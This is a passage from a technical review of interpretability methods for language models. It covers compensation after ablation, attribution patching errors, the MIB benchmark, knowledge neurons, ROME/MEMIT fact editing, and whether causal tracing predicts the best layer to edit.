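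On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and might also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The effect appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suspected was the cause.

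Compensation is less regular for single attention heads. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated heads in several models on ordinary text. Compensation was common in later layers but varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of it did not come from later heads or MLP layers at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and the remaining contributions count for more. In a head of the last layer, with no later components to respond, the change in the correct logit is

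change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 12, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.24 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.27. If S/S′ were 1.05, the logit would rise by 0.075. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the compensation. They also found that zero-ablating a head in Pythia-160M could raise the correct logit even when the head had been contributing positively to it.

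#### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a "backup" component is usually already active before the ablation, opposing the signal that the researcher removes. On their account, the opposition ends when the signal is removed, whereas the name "backup" suggests that the component starts working when another fails.

They tested this by removing the signal in stages. For a pair of prompts with opposite answers, let a and a′ be a component's activations and m their midpoint. Setting the activation to v corresponds to a dose of

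λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the contrast between the two prompts, and a dose of −1 replaces the activation with the one from the other prompt. In the earlier example of the singular-noun neuron, the activation was 4 on "The manager" and 1 on "The managers". The four replacement values then correspond to these doses:

| Replacement | Activation | Dose |
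|---|---|---|
| Value from the unrelated sentence | 3 | 0.33 |
| Average over ordinary text | 2 | −0.33 |
| Value from "The managers" | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.67 |

Ahmad and colleagues studied how four models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect. The researchers set these neurons to several doses and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the correct verdict. They fitted a straight line for each unit:

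contribution = own part + slope × λ

If a unit's own part is 0.5 and its slope is −2, it contributes −1.5 in an ordinary run and 0.5 at a dose of 0. Under the linear model, the unit responds to the signal in the same way at every dose, but a researcher who compared only those two runs might think it had started compensating for the missing signal.

Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted contributions at intermediate doses not used for fitting, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The response was linear only between −1 and 1, and levelled off beyond full reversal. The researchers had selected units whose weights promote or suppress truth-related words, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. Still, seven of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small's name task followed the same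 rule, and all seven were counterweights.

Some components seem to respond in a more complicated way. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the suppressing heads gradually stopped suppressing, as the counterweight account predicts, while the net contribution of backup heads grew. When the researchers removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads, the suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads did not compensate. The backup heads therefore seem to respond through some less direct route.

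#### What compensation does to the scores

Ablation underestimates a component's importance when later layers compensate for its removal. If a layer contributes 2 to the correct logit and later layers restore 70% of that, ablating the layer lowers the logit by 0.6. A layer that contributes 1 with no compensation would look more important.

The backups are harder to find. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablated the three heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 small's name task. They report that the name's lead, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because eight backup heads took over. They also prove that in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on those quantities can distinguish the two.

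To solve this, the researchers measure each candidate's ablation effect before and after removing the three main heads, then rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary ablation and 50% for chance. Removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage gave only 40%, so the result depended on which heads the researchers removed. The method needs a set of main components to start from, so it cannot solve overdetermination when no component stands out.

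Knowledge attribution has the same weakness, because each neuron's score equals the effect of zero-ablating that neuron or, when the program scales a whole layer at once, the scores add up to the effect of zero-ablating the layer. Either way, a neuron that is inactive on the ordinary prompt scores zero, because the formula multiplies the gradients by the neuron's activation.

Yu and Ananiadou's one-pass score has the opposite bias because it leaves out later layers. Compensation cannot hide a neuron's contribution, but the score can credit a neuron for a contribution that the next layer cancels. McGrath and colleagues' direct effects have the same limitation.

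Causal tracing is probably less sensitive to backups, because noise in the subject deprives both the main components and their backups of information. No backup is already producing the answer when a component is restored. However, restoring a signal also restores the counterweights that oppose it, so the indirect effect measures only the net gain. Input counterfactuals avoid the problem because every component responds as usual and the test measures only the final output, but this also means they cannot show which component was the main one and which was the backup.

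### Activations outside the normal range

Most of these methods put the model into states it would not reach by itself. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes a model too far from the activations it could actually have. For example, Rushing and Nanda saw the correct logit rise after zero ablation, which could mislead a researcher about what a head normally does.

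An intervention can put a model in an abnormal state even when each activation stays within its usual range. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Setting both to their averages puts them at the centre of the circle, a combination that never occurs, although each neuron may often be at its own average. Patching can create a similar mismatch, because it inserts a value from "The managers" while the rest of the model is still processing "The manager". Heimersheim and Nanda say only that patching tends to keep a model closer to its normal states than ablation does.

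The same concern applies to the noisy embeddings in causal tracing and to layer-scaled attribution, which uses fractions of a layer's normal output that may never occur in practice. Patrawala and colleagues found that when they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution, apparently replacing it. They caution that this may be a response to an artificial state and unrelated to how layers correct each other in ordinary runs.

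There is also a case for using such states. Mueller defends averages and values from unrelated texts as a practical way to show that a neuron can influence the output. Some properties may be visible only under unusual conditions. Joshi and colleagues compare a model to two iron filings, one magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. For example, researchers could discover backup heads only by disabling the heads they back up.

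Unusual states also matter when the aim is to control a model. Patrawala and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering a model required raising a feature to as much as ten times its highest observed value. Anyone who plans to deploy a model steered this way needs to know how it behaves in that state, even if the state is unnatural.

The objection is therefore strongest when researchers use an artificial state to explain an ordinary answer. An effect outside the normal range shows what a component can do, but its size may not reflect what the component did on the original prompt. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses levelled off outside the natural range, so a researcher who used only an extreme dose would underestimate how strongly the units respond to ordinary variation. Repeating a test with several replacement values, including some from closely matched prompts, can show whether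 a component's importance depends on pushing the model outside its normal range.

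## Gradient estimates of patching and measured comparisons

Exact patching requires a separate model run for every component on every prompt. In Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations, each of which would need its own run. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects of patches from gradients and run only the most promising patches.

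### From a patch to a gradient

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effect of a patch as the change in the activation multiplied by the gradient of the output:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corr) × y′(a_corr)

Here a_clean and a_corr are a component's activations in the clean and corrupted runs, y is the output measure, such as a logit difference, and y′ is its gradient with respect to the activation. If the activation is a vector, the product is a dot product. The method takes one forward pass on each prompt for the activations and one backward pass for the gradients of y with respect to every component. Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching when applied to every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

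The formula comes from a Taylor series. If δ is the change in the activation, then

y(a + δ) − y(a) = δ × y′(a) + ½δ² × y″(a) + …

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion, so it is exact only if the output is linear in the activation. A gradient from the corrupted run estimates the effect of restoring a clean activation, while a gradient from the clean run estimates the effect of patching in a corrupted one.

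Saturation can make both estimates badly wrong. In the earlier example, the probability of the correct answer was sigmoid(4w − 3), where w is a neuron's activation. Suppose w is 2 on "The capital of Ireland is" and 0.5 on "The capital of France is". The probability of "Dublin" is then 99.3% with the first value and 26.9% with the second.

| Method | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Exact patch | 72.4 |
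| Gradient at the clean activation | 4.0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted activation | 118.0 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 63.0 |
| Average of five gradients along the path | 73.1 |

At the clean activation the curve is almost flat, so the neuron looks irrelevant. At the corrupted activation the curve is steep, and the estimate exceeds 100 points, which is impossible for a probability. Averaging gradients between the two values repairs the problem:

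score = (a_clean − a_corr) × average of y′ between a_corr and a_clean

Attribution patching uses the integrated-gradients formula of knowledge attribution with a different baseline. It starts from the activation on another prompt and uses one gradient, while Dai and colleagues start from zero and use 20.

The averaged score of a single component equals the effect of the exact patch, so averaging saves time only when researchers move many components together. They either move the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in a few steps or move the activations one layer at a time. As with layer-scaled knowledge attribution, the scores then split the combined effect among interacting components and no longer equal the effects of patching each component separately.

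A single gradient cannot usefully estimate the effect of patching for some output measures. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, give the example of KL divergence, which measures how far a model's predictions have moved from the original ones. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every component gets a score of zero.

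### How large the errors are

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to its inputs have almost no effect on its attention, but a full patch may redirect it. To fix this, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

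The other reason is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.01. Such cases may be common, since later layers often counteract earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. They then run the actual patch on the highest-scoring components, which removes false positives but cannot recover components that the estimate missed.

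Nanda found the gradient approximation of patching decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for the whole residual stream. Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects and explained only 27% of their variation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects in one robot-control model.

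Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that adds the second term of the Taylor series, either once or in five smaller steps. Some of their results were:

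| Task and model | One gradient | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps | Average of ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Names, Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 8% | 4% | not run |
| Facts, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42% | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Facts, Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |
| Facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 51% | 49% | not run |

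The single correction made the estimates worse in Pythia because the change in activation was too large for two terms of the series to approximate its effect accurately. The same happens in the Dublin example, where adding the second term at the corrupted activation raises the estimate from 118 points to 282.

Errors were generally largest for factual recall, and no correction reduced them much. This is odd because an average of gradients for a single component should approach the exact effect. Ten steps may have been too few, or the estimates and the exact patches may have differed in some other way.

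According to Zhang and Wang, even the single correction takes two backward passes per head and prompt, which is more computation than an exact patch requires. Running the patch therefore makes more sense for a component with a doubtful score. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) takes this approach. In its GPT-2 experiment, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and errors on one set of prompts predicted errors on another well, so a few exact measurements could correct many estimates.

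### Causal tracing against integrated gradients

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Meng and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the hidden states, MLP outputs and attention outputs of GPT-2 XL on a few prompts they had also analysed with causal tracing. The heat maps were scattered and showed neither the peak at the last subject token nor the role of the middle MLP layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that integrated gradients picks up local features but misses the larger pattern that causal tracing reveals.

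The two methods did not have the same settings, however:

| Choice | Causal tracing | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Unit for hidden states | One token and layer | One token and layer |
| Unit for MLP and attention outputs | Ten adjacent layers | One layer |
| Baseline | State in the noisy run | Not stated, usually zero |
| Target | Correct answer | Predicted token |
| Quantity plotted | Change in probability | Length of the attribution vector |

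The targets coincide when the model answers correctly, but the other differences matter. Restoring a single MLP layer had almost no effect in causal tracing either, so the missing MLP peak may be due to examining single layers. Plotting a vector's length also discards signs. Contributions of +3 and −3 from two coordinates cancel out in their effect on the answer, but a vector of the two has a length of about 4.2.

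With matched settings, integrated gradients and causal tracing would produce the same hidden-state map. Integrated gradients can start from the noisy run and move a single state from its noisy value to its clean one. By completeness, the attributions of that state's coordinates then add up to the indirect effect that causal tracing measures. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of unit, baseline and summary can hide a pattern, not that gradients are inherently less informative. It also relies on visual inspection of a few examples and doesn't test whether the places that integrated gradients highlighted affected the answer.

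### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods more fairly by giving them all the same prompts and the same test. The benchmark has public leaderboards and a private test set. Its first track covers methods for finding circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a task. The four tasks are choosing between two names, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about a colour stated in the prompt, and answering school science questions from the ARC collection. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks that suit it.

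Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts, because the contrast between the original and the counterfactual largely defines the task. If one method swapped the two names in a sentence and another replaced a name with a random one, the two methods would be searching for different circuits.

To score a circuit, the researchers keep its connections intact, patch everything else with values from the counterfactual prompt, and compute

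faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference between the original and counterfactual answers, and the empty circuit is the model with every component patched. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit under test, the faithfulness is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75. Faithfulness is measured at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. The circuit–model distance is the area between the resulting curve and a perfect faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. A second measure, the area under the curve, is higher for circuits that improve performance on the task.

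The performance of small circuits hardly affects these areas. A method whose circuits explained nothing until they contained 5% of the connections, and everything from then on, would have a distance of only about 0.05. Such circuits would be a poor result for a researcher who hopes to find a handful of decisive components.

The table gives some of the distances, the mean distance over all 11 combinations of model and task, and results from a test on a model that the researchers trained to use a known circuit. The test score is the chance that a method ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it, so higher is better.

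| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Harder science, Llama | Mean distance | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patch of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | 0.28 |
| One gradient | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Averaged gradients, moving inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Averaged gradients, moving activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

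Averaging gradients while moving the inputs did best overall, but only slightly better than a single gradient, which did better on the harder science questions. Methods that scored whole components instead of connections did much worse, with mean distances of 0.30 to 0.38. This is partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, which makes these circuits large.

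Exact patching did best in GPT-2 but poorly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because it was so slow that they used fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately while the final test patches many at once. The second reason also applies to the gradient methods, so it cannot by itself explain the gap between them and exact patching.

The published comparison does not include knowledge attribution or causal tracing with noise, and in the first track only the science questions depend much on stored facts. A second track tests methods for finding the part of a hidden state that carries a particular variable, such as a city's country. The researchers swap in that part from another prompt and check whether the answer changes as predicted. For the country variable in Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy across layers was 57% for directions learned for the purpose, 50%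 for selected coordinates of the hidden state and 48% for selected sparse-autoencoder features. Features therefore had no advantage here, unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiments on erasing facts.

### Tracing several components at once

Most of these methods score components one at a time and then combine the winners. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search directly for a set of limited size with the largest joint effect. Trying every set is impossible, so they give each component a mask m between 0 and 1 and replace its output with a mixture:

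output = (1 − m) × ordinary output + m × output on the changed prompt

A mask of 0 leaves the component alone, and a mask of 1 patches it completely. Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together to minimise

1 / (1 + joint effect) + λ₁ × sum of m + λ₂ × sum of m(1 − m)

The first term rewards a large joint effect, the second penalises large sets, and the third pushes each mask towards 0 or 1. The program gradually raises λ₁ and λ₂ and stops when few enough masks exceed 0.5.

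Partial masks can reveal redundant causes that ablating one component at a time misses. In the earlier circuit that needs any two of three components, ablating one has no effect. But when all three masks are set to 0.5, changing any one of them changes the output.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on gender bias, using the ratio measure introduced by Vig and colleagues. When they patched 20% of the attention heads in GPT-2 medium, the effects were:

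| Way of choosing the heads | Joint effect | Search time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest separate effects | 0.201 | 2.8 |
| Greedy search, adding one head at a time | 0.224 | 357 |
| Masks | 0.218 | 1.6 |

The times cover the search for all set sizes. The masks gave a set nearly as strong as the one from greedy search, in a small fraction of the time. They do not always beat separate scores. For 10% of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B, the masks gave a set with an effect of 0.37, compared with 0.45 for the set of heads with the largest separate effects.

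The gap was much wider for coordinates of the MLP layers' output, which Yan and colleagues call neurons. In GPT-2 medium, as the sets grew, the effect of the coordinates with the highest separate scores levelled off, while the effect of those found with masks kept rising almost exponentially. The sets found with masks also included more coordinates from the first layer, while those chosen by separate scores drew more on later layers. A test on factual prompts in DistilGPT2 showed a similar gap.

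Part of this growth comes from the ratio measure, which makes joint effects exceed the sum of the separate ones even if the contributions to the logits are additive. For pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small, the joint effect differed from the sum by at most about 0.005, which is small compared with the effect of about 0.11 for the best sets. Pairs of MLP layers deviated much more, by between −37 and +11. The largest negative deviations are better evidence of interaction than the positive ones, because two patches that each raise the ratio cannot produce a negative deviation by adding to the logits independently.

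The search also selects for the strongest effect rather than the most typical one. It can leave out components that oppose the change, so the selected set may shift the output further than the changed prompt does. Such a set shows where an intervention is powerful, which is useful for reducing bias, but it may poorly describe how the model normally produces its answer.

### Scores without a known mechanism

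A low circuit–model distance shows that the model behaves almost normally on the tested prompts when researchers patch everything outside the circuit. Other circuits may pass the same test. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful, although the full model uses both.

The ranking of methods changed when the researchers knew the true circuit. Moving activations beat moving inputs, and exact patching did worse than chance. Using average activations instead of counterfactual ones as replacement values raised the single-gradient method's score on the known circuit from 0.73 to 0.78, but also raised its distance on GPT-2's name task from 0.03 to 0.28. These results are limited evidence about ordinary models because the known circuit belongs to one small model trained for the purpose, but they show that a method can become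 less faithful while recovering the true mechanism better.

A method that finds faithful circuits can still estimate the effects of individual components poorly. Zhang and Wang found that GIM, a gradient method designed to find faithful circuits, estimated the effects of single components less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. A researcher who wants to know how much one neuron contributes to "Dublin" therefore has to check the neuron with an exact patch rather than rely on a method's circuit score.

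## Whether the located sites store the fact

An exact patch can show that a neuron or layer affects an answer, but not that it stores the fact. A researcher who says that a model stores the location of the Space Needle in layer 17 could mean that a probe can decode "Seattle" from the layer's activations, that the model's answer depends on those activations, or that rewriting the layer's weights makes the model answer "Paris".

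Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. Elazar and colleagues found that probes could decode properties from BERT that its predictions did not depend on. An answer can also depend on activations in a place that stores nothing, such as the final state at the last token. And an edit can change the answer at a layer that played no part in producing the original one. Suppose MLP layers 5 to 8 together give "Seattle" a lead of 6 logits over "Paris", and a researcher rewrites layer 12 so that it adds 10 to the logit of "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although layer 12 had contributed nothing to "Seattle".

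### Knowledge neurons for grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' selection procedure to the English grammar rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. They took 283 determiner-noun pairs from 1,000 sentences such as "Carl cures those horses". They then put each pair into all 1,000 sentences and looked for neurons in BERT that raised the probability of the correct determiner across those sentences.

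One neuron in layer 10 (counting from 0) was selected for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Another, in layer 9, was selected for every pair with "these" or "those". Neither was selected for pairs of the opposite number. By the measures that Dai and colleagues had used, grammar was about as localised as facts. To narrow the selection to between two and five neurons, Niu and colleagues had to set the share of prompts in which a neuron must recur at 62% to 78% for six sets of grammar sentences, and at 52% to 81% for six factual relations. The neurons selected for grammar and for facts were both in BERT's top layers.

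Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely before a noun, and most singular words more likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common with a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together and follows the rule of grammar only approximately.

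The intervention seldom changed BERT's choice. In the most affected of four sets of sentences, BERT preferred the correct determiner 94.8% of the time, down from 100%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

They argue that these effects are too small for the neurons to be where the model stores a fact or a rule. In their view, MLP neurons contain "token expression patterns", or regularities in how words occur, and the rest of the model determines the final output.

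Much of this evidence is compatible with localisation. If the method selects a neuron for every plural determiner and no singular one, it has succeeded, and finding such neurons for grammar does not show that facts lack them. The 5.2% figure is also hard to interpret, because other neurons may carry the same information, and because a word can lose most of its probability and remain more likely than the alternative. If "those" starts at 40% and "that" at 1%, "those" can fall to 4% and still be ahead.

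The grammar results weaken one inference from the original work. The procedure finds a few neurons for a pattern of word use as readily as for a fact about Ireland, so finding them for a fact is poor evidence that the model stores that fact as a separate item.

### Rank-one model editing

Meng and colleagues tested storage by writing new facts into the weights of a single MLP layer. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats the layer's second matrix, W, as a memory that converts keys into values. A key k is the full list of the layer's neuron activations at one token, and the value Wk is the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key that represents the Space Needle, a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and a change to W that links them.

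To find the key, ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the landmark's name, and averages the neuron activations at the name's last token. Averaging removes most of the influence of any one text.

Gradient descent searches for the value, a vector v* that makes "Paris" as likely as possible when it replaces the layer's output at the last subject token. The objective also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the landmark as the same kind of thing. The weights stay fixed during this search.

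ROME then changes the matrix in a single step:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here k* is the key for the Space Needle and Ŵ is the new matrix. Multiplying both sides by k* gives Ŵk* = v*, so the layer now produces the desired value for that key. The update is called "rank-one" because the added term is the product of one column and one row of numbers.

The matrix C limits the damage to other facts by accounting for how strongly keys from ordinary text (Meng and colleagues used Wikipedia) vary in each direction. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by the fraction (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*) of the full change. Suppose keys have two uncorrelated coordinates, the average square of the first is four times that of the second, and k* is (1, 1). A key of (1, 0) then receives 20% of the change and a key of (0, 1) receives 80%. Without C, each would receive 50%, so including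 C shifts the edit toward the direction that ordinary text uses less.

MEMIT, the follow-up method, spreads the change over several layers. It computes a target state for the output of the last of these layers, then edits the layers in order. At each layer, it divides the remaining gap to the target equally among the layers not yet edited. With four layers, the first edit closes a quarter of the gap, the second a third of the remainder, and so on.

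To evaluate ROME, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to which models initially give low probabilities. They counted an edit as successful if the false answer became more likely than the true one. They also tested paraphrases, and similar subjects for which the true answer should stay ahead. The results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL were:

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects keep the true answer |
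|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well on all three. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers rated text generated after ROME edits as more consistent with the new fact than text generated after the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

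Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject. They carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, within the range where tracing had shown the strongest MLP effects. Editing late attention layers made the model repeat the new statement without applying it more widely. Meng and colleagues took the agreement between tracing and editing as confirmation that middle MLP layers store facts, because restoring activations and rewriting weights are very different interventions.

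However, ROME edits would probably work best in the middle layers regardless of where the model stored the original fact. ROME's key has to identify the subject, so the edit must come after the model has recognised the name but before attention passes the subject's properties to the last token. Both conditions would hold in the middle layers even if subject embeddings stored the facts, as Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues proposed.

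### What a successful edit leaves unchanged

Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME changes more than the completion of a particular phrase. They edited GPT-2 XL so that it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". The edited model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

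In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, ROME changed the edited statement in 96% to 100% of cases. It did much worse when the test reversed the statement or used a related word. In a related-word test, for example, a model edited to change Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics should also call Anaxagoras a linguist. The earlier evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite found a similar gap, with edits carrying over to simple paraphrases about 90% of the time but to logical consequences only about 50%. For example, if Watts Humphrey attended Harvard instead of Trinity College, then Humphrey studied in Boston and not in Dublin.

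When Niu and colleagues applied causal tracing to grammar, they no longer saw a separation between an early region dominated by MLP layers and a late region dominated by attention. Many factual prompts did not show it either. Niu and colleagues conclude that the split in function between the two kinds of layer is less stable than Meng and colleagues had proposed.

The failed reversals are a serious limitation of ROME as an editing tool, but they are weaker evidence about storage. Meng and colleagues say that each edit works in only one direction, and suggest that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". If so, ROME may have overwritten one record and left the other intact. Some of the tests also require more than the edit implies. The edited model continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy",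 which is consistent with Rome also being the capital of Canada.

Whether such records count as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined. If it has to survive reversal and the use of synonyms, a fair test would also apply these standards to facts the model learned in training. If only the edited fact fails, the edit is defective, but if both kinds fail, the problem lies in how the model represents facts in general.

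Niu and colleagues recommend studying whole circuits instead of only MLP weights. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this, mainly in GPT-2, by removing connections between components one at a time and keeping those that mattered. For 14 kinds of knowledge, such as the language of a country, they built circuits that kept less than 10% of the connections in GPT-2 medium. On the facts used to build them, the circuits ranked the correct answer in the top ten 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the full model. The circuits combined MLP layers with attention heads that read the subject and others that read the relation.

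Yao and colleagues found that, in models edited with ROME, the new answer entered the residual stream mainly at the edited layer and later attention heads carried it to the last token. The edit therefore relied on heads that the model already used for recall. This helps explain why changing one MLP matrix can change an answer even when many components normally produce it.

### Whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit

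If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layer where that fact's trace is strongest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. The traces of many facts peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3, and others in layers 16 to 20.

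For each fact, Hase and colleagues restored five MLP layers at a time and measured what share of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to write a false answer into the model at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 2% to 99% scores 0.99.

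At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. Facts with a strong trace at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict the rewrite score from the choice of layer, the tracing effect or both. R² is the share of the variation in scores that each prediction explained:

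| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer was known, the trace explained only another 0.1% of the variation.

These numbers make tracing look worse than the experiment justifies, because ROME succeeded at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variation was therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But the conclusion does not depend on ROME's near-perfect scores. Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with fine-tuning, where the choice of layer explained less of the variation, and when they scored edits by their effect on paraphrases or similar subjects. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting representations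 to zero instead of restoring them.

#### Making editing more like tracing

Editing and tracing differ in more than the type of intervention. ROME adds a false answer to a model that is processing an ordinary prompt, whereas tracing recovers the true answer from a corrupted one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, some of them closer to tracing. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the tasks were:

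| Task | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|
| Standard edit | Make "Sweden" likely |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the answer from the corrupted run likely |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" likely even though noise corrupts the subject |

The study tested each task with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in scores. Adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%.

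The gain was largest for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing explained about 3% more of the variation, compared with at most about 1.5% in the other tasks. Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to the noisy subject, since the other tasks gave similar results regardless of which answer they targeted or whether they raised or lowered its probability. The gain was statistically significant but of little practical use, because even for Fact Forcing, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using each fact's trace to choose the layer.

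#### Two questions or one

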